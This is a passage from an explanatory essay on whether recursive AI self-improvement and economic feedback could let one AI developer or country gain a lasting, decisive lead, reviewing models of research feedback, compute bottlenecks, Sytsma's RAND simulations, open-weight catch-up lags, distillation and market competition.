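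US government finances could also explain the falls in yields. Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth brings in much more tax but adds little to government spending. This makes the government's debt safer, so lenders accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion and, if markets took full account of it, lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Yields fell by roughly a tenth of that around AI releases.

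Kung, Paron and their co-author acknowledge that Congress might use the extra revenue to cut taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003, in which case the debt would be no safer. Björkegren's finding that corporate bonds moved in a similar way also counts against their explanation, since taxes don't back corporate bonds. But corporate yields tend to follow government yields, so the finding isn't decisive.

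Maresca's newer model fits Björkegren's results better. If investors expect closed models to concentrate the gains among a few shareholders and open models to spread them more widely, yields should fall after closed releases and rise after open ones, as they did. That would suggest bond investors take the possibility of a concentrated AI industry seriously. But Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right. Bond yields alone also can't show whether investors expect one dominant developer or five.

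## Is the feedback from AI to AI research strong enough?

Progress inside AI laboratories might show whether one developer will get further and further ahead of the rest, which bond yields can't. A leader's relative advantage grows only if AI progress becomes faster than exponential. Whether that happens depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one.

### The condition for runaway progress

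Economists often describe this feedback with the equation

*dy/dt* = *y*^(1−β).

Here *y* is the level of the technology, such as the amount of AI work a developer gets from each chip, and *dy/dt* is how fast it rises. Dividing by *y* gives a growth rate of *y*^(−β), so β determines how progress affects the growth rate. When *y* quadruples, the growth rate halves if β is ½, stays the same if β is 0, and doubles if β is −½. The table shows what happens to *y* if it starts at 1.

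| Years | β = ½ | β = 0 | β = −½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Growth explodes if β is below 0, is exponential if β is 0, and slows if β is above 0, in the sense that its percentage rate falls. Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity equal to 1 − β, so their threshold of 1 corresponds to β = 0.

β is the balance of two effects. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises β. But if AI can do the research, better software also gives the developer more researchers, which lowers β. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of Alder's software lets it run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Some of them duplicate one another's work, so together they work only 1.4 times as fast. If the next percentage gain is twice as hard to find, Alder's growth rate falls by about 30%, and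 β is ½. If the gain is only 1.2 times as hard to find, the growth rate rises by about 17%, and β is roughly −0.2.

Without AI researchers, only the first effect remains. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Studies of past software and AI progress also estimate β to be above 0 when they exclude AI's help with research.

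### Several loops at once

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback loops that run outside software. Better AI can design better chips, which run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Higher output also pays for more research. Under simple assumptions, the strengths of these loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would die out on its own, but economic loops with a strength of 0.4 would raise the total to 1.1, above the threshold of 1.

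Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years.

This simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so the six years are not a forecast from today. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, by contrast, growth slowed if people always had to do some essential tasks. The two models differ mainly in how much work AI eventually takes over, and how soon.

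### How close today's feedback is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the feedback is now. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

Making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, which suggests that a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. The feedback loop therefore sustains itself if those 6.5 points make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

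Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no help in February 2025, their estimate implies a productivity gain of 9% per point. To reach the threshold, their productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

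The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only people's work, while research also needs compute. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency rises tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9%. So the calculation is better evidence that the feedback is fairly near the threshold than that it is safely below it. In a note on the paper, METR said that the most uncertain link in the loop is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and that it couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

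### Whether compute limits the loop

AI researchers have to test many of their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If Alder gets ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, they may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Or they may design better experiments and need fewer of them.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether compute and researchers can easily replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If developers responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest the two are easy to substitute.

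Like Jones and Tonetti, Whitfill and Wu use σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, better software could cause an explosion without any new chips, as long as ideas didn't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, the shortage of compute eventually stops the loop, unless ideas get easier to find so quickly that even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

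Two ways of estimating σ gave opposite answers. When research compute was measured by the total amount available, σ was 2.58. When it was measured by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models, σ was about zero.

The same history can support both answers. Suppose Alder's research compute per employee grows tenfold, but its largest model also needs ten times as much compute to train. By the first measure, Alder has replaced a lot of labour with compute. By the second, each employee can run as many full-size experiments as before, as one would expect if people and experiments couldn't replace each other at all.

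The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its R&D compute that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter much, but if the ratio changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

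Small experiments could make compute less of a limit. If researchers can learn the same thing from a model a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one would have used. AI that was better than people at learning from small models would therefore need less compute. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that improvements in the main stage of training have brought larger gains in large models, about 2.5-fold a year, than in small ones, 1.5-fold. A better algorithm might then be of little use until the developer had enough chips to train a bigger model. Another possible explanation for the gap is that researchers expected to have more compute and so looked for methods that suit large models.

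If compute does limit the loop, Alder will need both the best AI and more research compute than Birch to pull ahead. Chip makers can sell to either of them.

### How long each round takes

The equation assumes that every improvement helps with research immediately, but a developer usually has to train and test a model before it can help build the next one. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the length of each round the generation time and examines its effect in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

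Ord discusses a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until computers become infinitely fast after four years.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months, but each later one takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start rather than infinitely fast.

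Ord proves that a model with separate rounds of improvement can reach infinity only if the rounds shorten towards zero quickly enough, however large the improvements are. He thinks it highly unlikely that developers could make rounds arbitrarily short. This is an objection to taking Davidson and colleagues' singularity literally, which few people do.

This objection is much weaker against the idea that one developer could pull far ahead. Suppose each round takes six months and adds *y*² to *y*. In two years *y* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, while a rival one round behind is still at 42. This growth never reaches infinity, but it is faster than exponential and makes a lead grow enormously.

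Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can also depend on the units. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But each gain of a given number of points multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so the odds have risen exponentially. Ord points out that measures of AI's general ability have the same problem. Computational efficiency is easier to measure, but a model of efficiency predicts only how many AI researchers a developer can run and leaves out how clever they are.

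Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that RSI probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still considered one credible.

### Why code isn't research speed

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much.

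Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures how much code people produce and not how good or useful it is. Some of the code is for things that staff wouldn't otherwise have bothered to make. Engineers also have to review the code, and reviewing has become a new bottleneck.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four for coding and six for running experiments, checking results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes six and a half weeks, so research is only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take six weeks.

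Claude is also getting better at the other six weeks' work, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic looked at 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the work had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

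How much AI can improve a program also depends on how much people have already improved it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude had to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Its average speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a harder version of this problem that METR gave to AI agents. The agents had to speed up a training program whose running time volunteers had already cut from 45 minutes to under two. With up to $10,000 to spend on each attempt, the best two models achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The contrast with the 52-fold speed-up shows how quickly easy gains can run out, though newer models may do better.

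### How much faster progress has become

METR also measures AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI can complete half the time. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that this horizon was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. METR later found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

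METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, which may make AI look more useful than it is in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in practice. OpenAI's measure, which requires success 80% of the time, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic.

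A time horizon measures what AI can do, not how fast AI research is going. The best evidence on the speed of research is METR's study of Anthropic's internal data, described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed staff. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause.

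Some of Anthropic's staff thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR's figure has its own problems, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration that seemed to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024, so a new training method can also speed up progress. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said it saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months but wasn't confident about this, and outsiders can't check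 because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

A doubling of speed doesn't show that β is below 0, though Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full RSI less than a year away. If AI had doubled every researcher's output last year and never helped any further, progress would be twice as fast at first and then slow down again as ideas got harder to find. Runaway growth requires the speed to keep rising even if the developer gets no more staff or chips, and Anthropic has been getting more of both.

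### Where the loop runs

A strong feedback loop favors a single winner only if it runs inside one company. But developers read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and use similar tools. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several developers that learn from each other in this way.

Burtsev's model gives each developer a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. It measures how much further progress an improvement leads to, after accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The effects of an improvement grow from round to round if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

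Suppose Alder and Birch each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so an improvement worth 100 leads to another worth 70, then 49, and so on. Now suppose each company also learns from the other, so an improvement worth 100 at one leads to an improvement worth 40 at the other.

| Round | Alder | Birch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| 2 | 65 | 56 | 121 |

The total grows by 10% each round. The industry as a whole is self-amplifying, even though neither company would be on its own.

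This weakens the case for a leader keeping its discoveries to itself. If Alder stopped Birch from learning from it, Alder's improvements would lead only to more improvements at Alder, and they would fade. Alder could still learn from Birch, but Birch's improvements would fade too, because none of the progress they caused at Alder would reach Birch. Alder might get further ahead of Birch, but it would have broken the feedback loop that was speeding up its own research.

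If Alder's own number were 1.2, its improvements would keep growing without any help from Birch, and secrecy would set it back much less. The case for a lone winner therefore requires a strong feedback loop inside one company, which is harder to establish than a strong loop across the industry.

Burtsev also simulates two groups of three developers, an open group that shares a lot and a closed group that shares little. The open group's reproduction numbers are all below 1, while the closed group's leader starts at exactly 1. The open group puts in 20% less research effort but gets from AGI to a much more capable AI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed group. Burtsev chose the inputs for illustration, so the result shows only that sharing can matter more than effort.

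METR's study suggests that much of the feedback loop already runs inside Anthropic, whose researchers mostly use its own models. Another part runs through Anthropic's customers, whose payments buy chips for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this economic loop can speed up one company's progress without much effect on the wider economy.

But other developers besides Anthropic have their own feedback loops. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Burtsev says researchers still need to measure how improvements transfer between organisations. Until they do, evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company can't show how well that company would do without its rivals.

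## Does an early lead grow or fade?

A leading developer might pull further ahead even without a strong feedback loop inside its laboratory, because people who use its AI generate data that can improve the next model, and their payments buy more chips. But rivals copy what they can. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models these effects together to work out when a lead grows and when it fades.

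Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't imply that the leader can dominate anyone by force.

### How a lead can feed itself

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, *x*, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, is the difference in how much work they use it for. The hardware gap, *h*, is the difference in the chips, data centres and power they have for running it.

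Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, a gap of 1 means the leader has 2.7 times as much, and a gap of 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

Suppose that both economies have all the hardware they need and that the leader's initial head start is over. The first two gaps then change as follows:

*dx/dt* = λx·*x* + β·*z*

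*dz/dt* = ρ·*x* + λz·*z*

Here β (unrelated to the β in the last section) measures how much AI improves when people use it more, and ρ measures how much more people use AI when it improves. λx and λz measure how fast each gap grows or shrinks on its own, and they are negative if the follower tends to catch up. For example, if λx is −0.2, copying closes about a fifth of the technology gap each year.

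When λx and λz are both negative, the lead grows if

βρ > λx·λz.

To see why, suppose the technology gap is held at 1. The deployment gap would settle at ρ/|λz|, where growth and catching up cancel out. A deployment gap of that size would support a technology gap of βρ/(λx·λz). If this is more than 1, the original gap supports a larger one, so the gap keeps growing.

In one of Sytsma's examples, the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and the follower catches up. In another, the "development flywheel", use and improvement strongly reinforce each other.

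| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx and λz | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| β and ρ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 each |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| λx·λz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Result | The lead fades | The lead grows |

In the scaling wall, the gap halves about every four years. In the flywheel, it doubles about every year as long as there is enough hardware. A leader that starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment is 21% ahead after one year, 47% ahead after two and more than twice as far along as the follower after three.

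The flywheel doesn't require AI that improves itself, since the follower copies the leader's technology quite quickly. But it requires very strong feedback. With a β of 0.9, a leader that used 10% more AI than the follower would gain about another 9% in technology every year from the extra experience alone. Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI, and Sytsma lets both range from 0 to 1.

### When hardware runs short

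A leader that wants to use more AI eventually needs more chips. In the full model, a shortage of hardware limits deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run. The leader can spend some of its extra income on hardware. μ measures how strongly a lead in income increases the hardware gap, and λh measures how quickly that gap closes on its own.

If capital moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, the lead now grows when

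βμ > λx·(λh + μ).

In Sytsma's "stable gap" example, all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plenty of hardware, the lead would grow, because βρ would be 0.08 and λx·λz 0.0225. With scarce hardware, the left side of the new condition is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the lead fades, but by only about 2% a year. At that rate it would take some 30 years to halve.

In the flywheel, where μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, the figures are 0.09 and 0.02. So the lead keeps growing even when hardware is scarce, but the gap takes more than four years to double instead of one. A chip shortage can slow the leader without helping the follower catch up, because the richer economy can afford more chips.

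### The simulations

No one knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs cover eight scenarios, which combine a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months with capital that adjusts quickly or slowly. The table shows results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital | Lead fades | Lead grows, but to less than 100 times the follower's income | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income within 20 years |
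|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

The length of the head start mainly affects how far the leader gets. It has little effect on whether the lead fades, which happens in 20% to 24% of runs in every scenario. A leader that starts level with the follower has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years.

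In the runs where the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's, which is hardly dominance. These runs count as decisive advantages because the gap was still growing.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx. When λx is positive, a technology lead grows without help from deployment or hardware, which is how the model represents recursive self-improvement. In 80 of the other runs, the leader reached the gap by reinvesting its income in hardware. The flywheel alone was enough in only two runs, mostly because a growing leader soon runs short of chips.

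### Why the shares aren't probabilities

Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs a technology lead reinforces itself by assumption. In this model, the lead always grows when λx is positive.

| Technology lead | Runs (approximate) | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforces itself | 2,500 | 1,942 (78%) |
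| Fades on its own | 1,500 | 82 (5%) |

Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that λx was positive would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, and someone who thought there was a 50% chance would put it at about 42%. The model doesn't estimate the chance that λx is positive, because it takes λx as given. Sytsma describes the results as conditional on the assumptions, not as a forecast.

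The upper limit of 0.5 is also questionable. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. If automated research made progress four times as fast, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying, which leaves about 0.5.

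But 0.5 is how much the gap would grow in a year, while λx is that growth divided by the size of the gap. The two are equal only when the leader is 2.7 times as advanced as the follower. When the leader is 55 times as advanced, a λx of 0.5 makes the gap grow four times as fast as the calculation supports, so the most extreme runs are probably too extreme.

Even the 5% figure for leads that don't reinforce themselves depends heavily on guesses. At the middle of their ranges, β and ρ are both 0.5, so βρ is 0.25, while the middle of the remaining ranges gives a λx·λz of only about 0.034. So a typical run would diverge if it had enough hardware, because the ranges for β and ρ go up to 1.

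The model also assumes that AI can do any job a person can, so it leaves out most of the weak links that limit growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. In an appendix, Sytsma finds that if some work still required people, the size and timing of the income gap would change, but a decisive advantage would still be possible.

### Acting late

Sytsma reran the hundredfold cases with two kinds of policy, assuming the follower does nothing until the leader's income is five times its own. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. *Ecosystem containment* uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap.

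| Policy | Technology lead reinforces itself | Technology lead fades on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, medium strength | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

When technology reinforces itself, even strong denial usually delays the hundredfold gap by only about a year. Starting earlier raises the success rate, but only to about 25%. Denial works much better when the leader depends on reinvesting its income, because it breaks the link between income and hardware. However, that result comes from only about 80 runs.

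The success rates are low mainly because the policies have small effects, so a larger policy might still work. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so if λx was 0.3, it is still 0.24 afterwards and the lead keeps reinforcing itself. A policy that made the leader share most of its discoveries might lower λx by far more, but Sytsma didn't test one.

### From countries to companies

The two economies in the model could be the United States and China, but they could not be companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Sytsma assumes competitive markets within each economy, so the leading economy could have one AI developer or many. Applying the same reasoning to companies would require redefining β as how much a developer learns from its customers, ρ as how many customers a better model attracts, and μ as how many chips the extra revenue buys.

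A company's lead might fade faster than a country's. A country that falls behind has less income to spend on hardware, but a company that falls behind can still borrow, sell shares or use profits from another business, as Google and Meta do with advertising. Staff and ideas also move more easily between companies than between countries. However, a company can lose its customers to a rival within months, faster than a country could lose its whole economy.

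*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* finds a threshold for companies that resembles Sytsma's for countries. The threshold depends on how strongly user data improves a model and how quickly that data becomes obsolete. When developers trained mostly on the same public text, conditions favoured competition. As they rely more on user feedback and on data generated by their own models, the paper predicts a natural monopoly, in which one company supplies the whole market even if nobody breaks the rules.

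User feedback may favour closed models in particular. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies a first technical area where closed developers can dominate open-weight models, potentially by training directly on user feedback. Open-weight developers often never see how people use their models, because users run them on their own computers or rent them from somebody else. But every developer with many customers has this advantage, so it could leave several large companies rather than one.

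### Korinek and Vipra's case for concentration

INET's *Neural Network Effects* summarises a 2024 warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra that the AI market might tip towards one or a few companies. As of October 2024, 14 companies had made models better than the original GPT-4, and some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which rivals cut prices until they only cover costs, but saw several reasons why it might not last.

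One factor is the fixed cost of training. The compute used to train frontier models had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years, and training a single model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Serving another customer is cheap by comparison.

Suppose customers pay developers $60 billion a year more than it costs to run their models, and each developer has to spend $10 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier. The market can support six developers. If the cost of training triples to $30 billion, it can support only two. But if that $60 billion also triples, there is still room for six. So rising training costs reduce the number of developers the market can support only if they rise faster than that margin.

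At Anthropic, however, revenue has so far grown faster than spending on compute. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, while its revenue rose about 14-fold, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that the company had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.59 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion.

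This could reverse. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic's contracts for compute and other infrastructure could total up to $807 billion, including some it can cancel. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* points out that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending. If the whole market grew more slowly than developers expected, they would still have to pay for much of the compute, and weaker developers might not survive.

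Korinek and Vipra's other reasons why an early lead could last or grow include the feedback loops through users' data and AI research, and customers' reluctance to switch. Technology companies that own cloud services could also deny rival developers the compute they need, a practice economists call foreclosure.

### More developers and lower prices

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% over the same period, which means the price of a given level of quality roughly halved every year.

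Customers' bills can rise even as the price per word drops, because AI agents process far more text to finish a job than a chatbot does to answer a question.

The OECD also tracks which models offer the best performance for their price. The number of developers that have reached this "economic frontier" rose from two to eight in three years, and models usually stay on it for only a few months. But a cheap, mediocre model can be on this frontier if no better model costs as little, so its maker may be no threat to the company with the best model.

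The lead has also changed hands often. In Epoch AI's scores for general ability, OpenAI took the lead with GPT-5 in August 2025, Google with Gemini 3 Pro in November, and OpenAI again with GPT-5.2 in December. Google regained it in February 2026, and OpenAI in March. The differences were often only a point or so, less than the uncertainty in the scores, so some of these changes were really ties.

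Anthropic did better in the second half of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 3 December. Earlier versions, released in June and early September, were the first to reach the scores that the best American and Chinese open-weight models now have. This could be the start of a lasting lead, but half a year is too short to tell.

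The companies that supply developers face much less competition. In 2023, according to the OECD, Nvidia had about 90% of the market for the graphics processors used in AI, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because of self-improving AI and partly because developers may give only selected customers access to their best models. So suppliers' decisions could end competition among developers, even if no developer ever gets far ahead.

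### How long it takes to catch up

Open-weight models are a useful test of how long a lead lasts, because any company with enough compute can offer a model once its weights are public. Raschka counts the days from when a closed model first reached a given score to when an open-weight model with that score was first available.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
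| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The best open model's lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its Chinese developer, Moonshot, published the weights, and 93 days behind a month later, on 3 December 2026.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI first estimated an average lag of three months, and later four months for the period since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on tests of hacking ability. The choice of tests can greatly change the result. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the frontier in July 2024, whereas SemiAnalysis considers it the first open model to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then more than a year old.

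The real lead may be longer than these figures, for two reasons. Developers of open models may train them on questions similar to those in well-known tests, so the models do better on the tests than in ordinary work. Raschka also points out that developers of closed models may reach a score privately before they release a model. The private model is the one that matters for recursive self-improvement, because the developer can use it for research before releasing it.

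Even so, followers have been catching up much faster than Sytsma's simulations assume. With the lowest λx in the simulations, −0.30, half of a technology gap takes 2.3 years to close. If a company's lead halved within six months of its last improvement, λx would be about −1.4. With a λz of −0.2, λx·λz would then be 0.28. That is enough to make a lead fade when β and ρ are both 0.5, which makes βρ 0.25, but not enough to stop the flywheel, where βρ is 0.81. This is only a rough comparison, because matching a company's test scores isn't the same as matching all of its technology.

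A follower can also fall further behind in ability while its lag in months stays the same. When AI's time horizon was doubling every seven months, a company four months ahead could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as its follower could. With a doubling every four months, the same lead means tasks twice as long. So a follower could stay four months behind for years while the leader's advantage became more valuable to customers.

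### How much of the catching up is copying

Some followers have relied on the leaders' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

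In October 2026 Anthropic made this kind of copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says new methods cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The company restricted access to Claude's reasoning, the working a model produces before its answer, and banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

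If distillation was a main reason for the short lags, they should now get longer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, up from three to six. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in early November. But Moonshot would have done most of the training before Anthropic's new defences were in place, so the next few Chinese releases will be better evidence.

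They won't settle the question, though, because the United States has also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Either change could explain a longer lag. If distillation turns out to have mattered a lot, the leader partly controls how quickly its lead fades. In Sytsma's terms, Anthropic can raise λx by guarding its model's outputs more carefully, but it can't hide them from customers completely while it sells the model.

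### Who gets the customers and the money

Good figures for developers' market shares are hard to find, as the OECD acknowledges, but better data exist for some services that route customers' requests to many different models. On one of them, OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of companies' usage rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. These companies chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most.

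The 63% measures how much text the models processed, not how much customers paid. If American models cost three times as much per word, the Chinese models' 63% of usage would be about 36% of spending, and if they cost ten times as much, it would be less than 15%. Kimi K3 costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Claude Fable 5, but many other open models are much cheaper. On Vercel, open-weight models processed most of the text in August, while Anthropic received most of the money.

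Price competition among leading AI developers intensified in July 2026. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reports that Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released strong models within eight days of one another. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 was less than half the price of Opus 4.8 and competitive with it on coding tests. Big Technology predicted that there might eventually be six or more frontier developers instead of two or three, which could cut their margins sharply.

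Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the quarter that began that month, after its revenue more than doubled the quarter before. Five customers account for about a quarter of the company's revenue, according to Muppidi and Hirsch, so it would be noticeably hurt if a few large companies moved to a cheaper model.

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which leading developers seemed to be selling at close to cost. There are more competitors now, yet Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. It can do so because competition has mostly cut the price of AI that several companies can supply, while many customers pay extra for the newest models.

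High margins on the newest models show that a lead is valuable, but they don't show that it is growing. A developer whose lead was growing by itself should eventually be able to spend a smaller share of its revenue on staying ahead. Anthropic isn't in that position yet, since research and other running expenses still use up most of its margin.

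## Would the leader sell its best AI, or keep it and compete with its customers?

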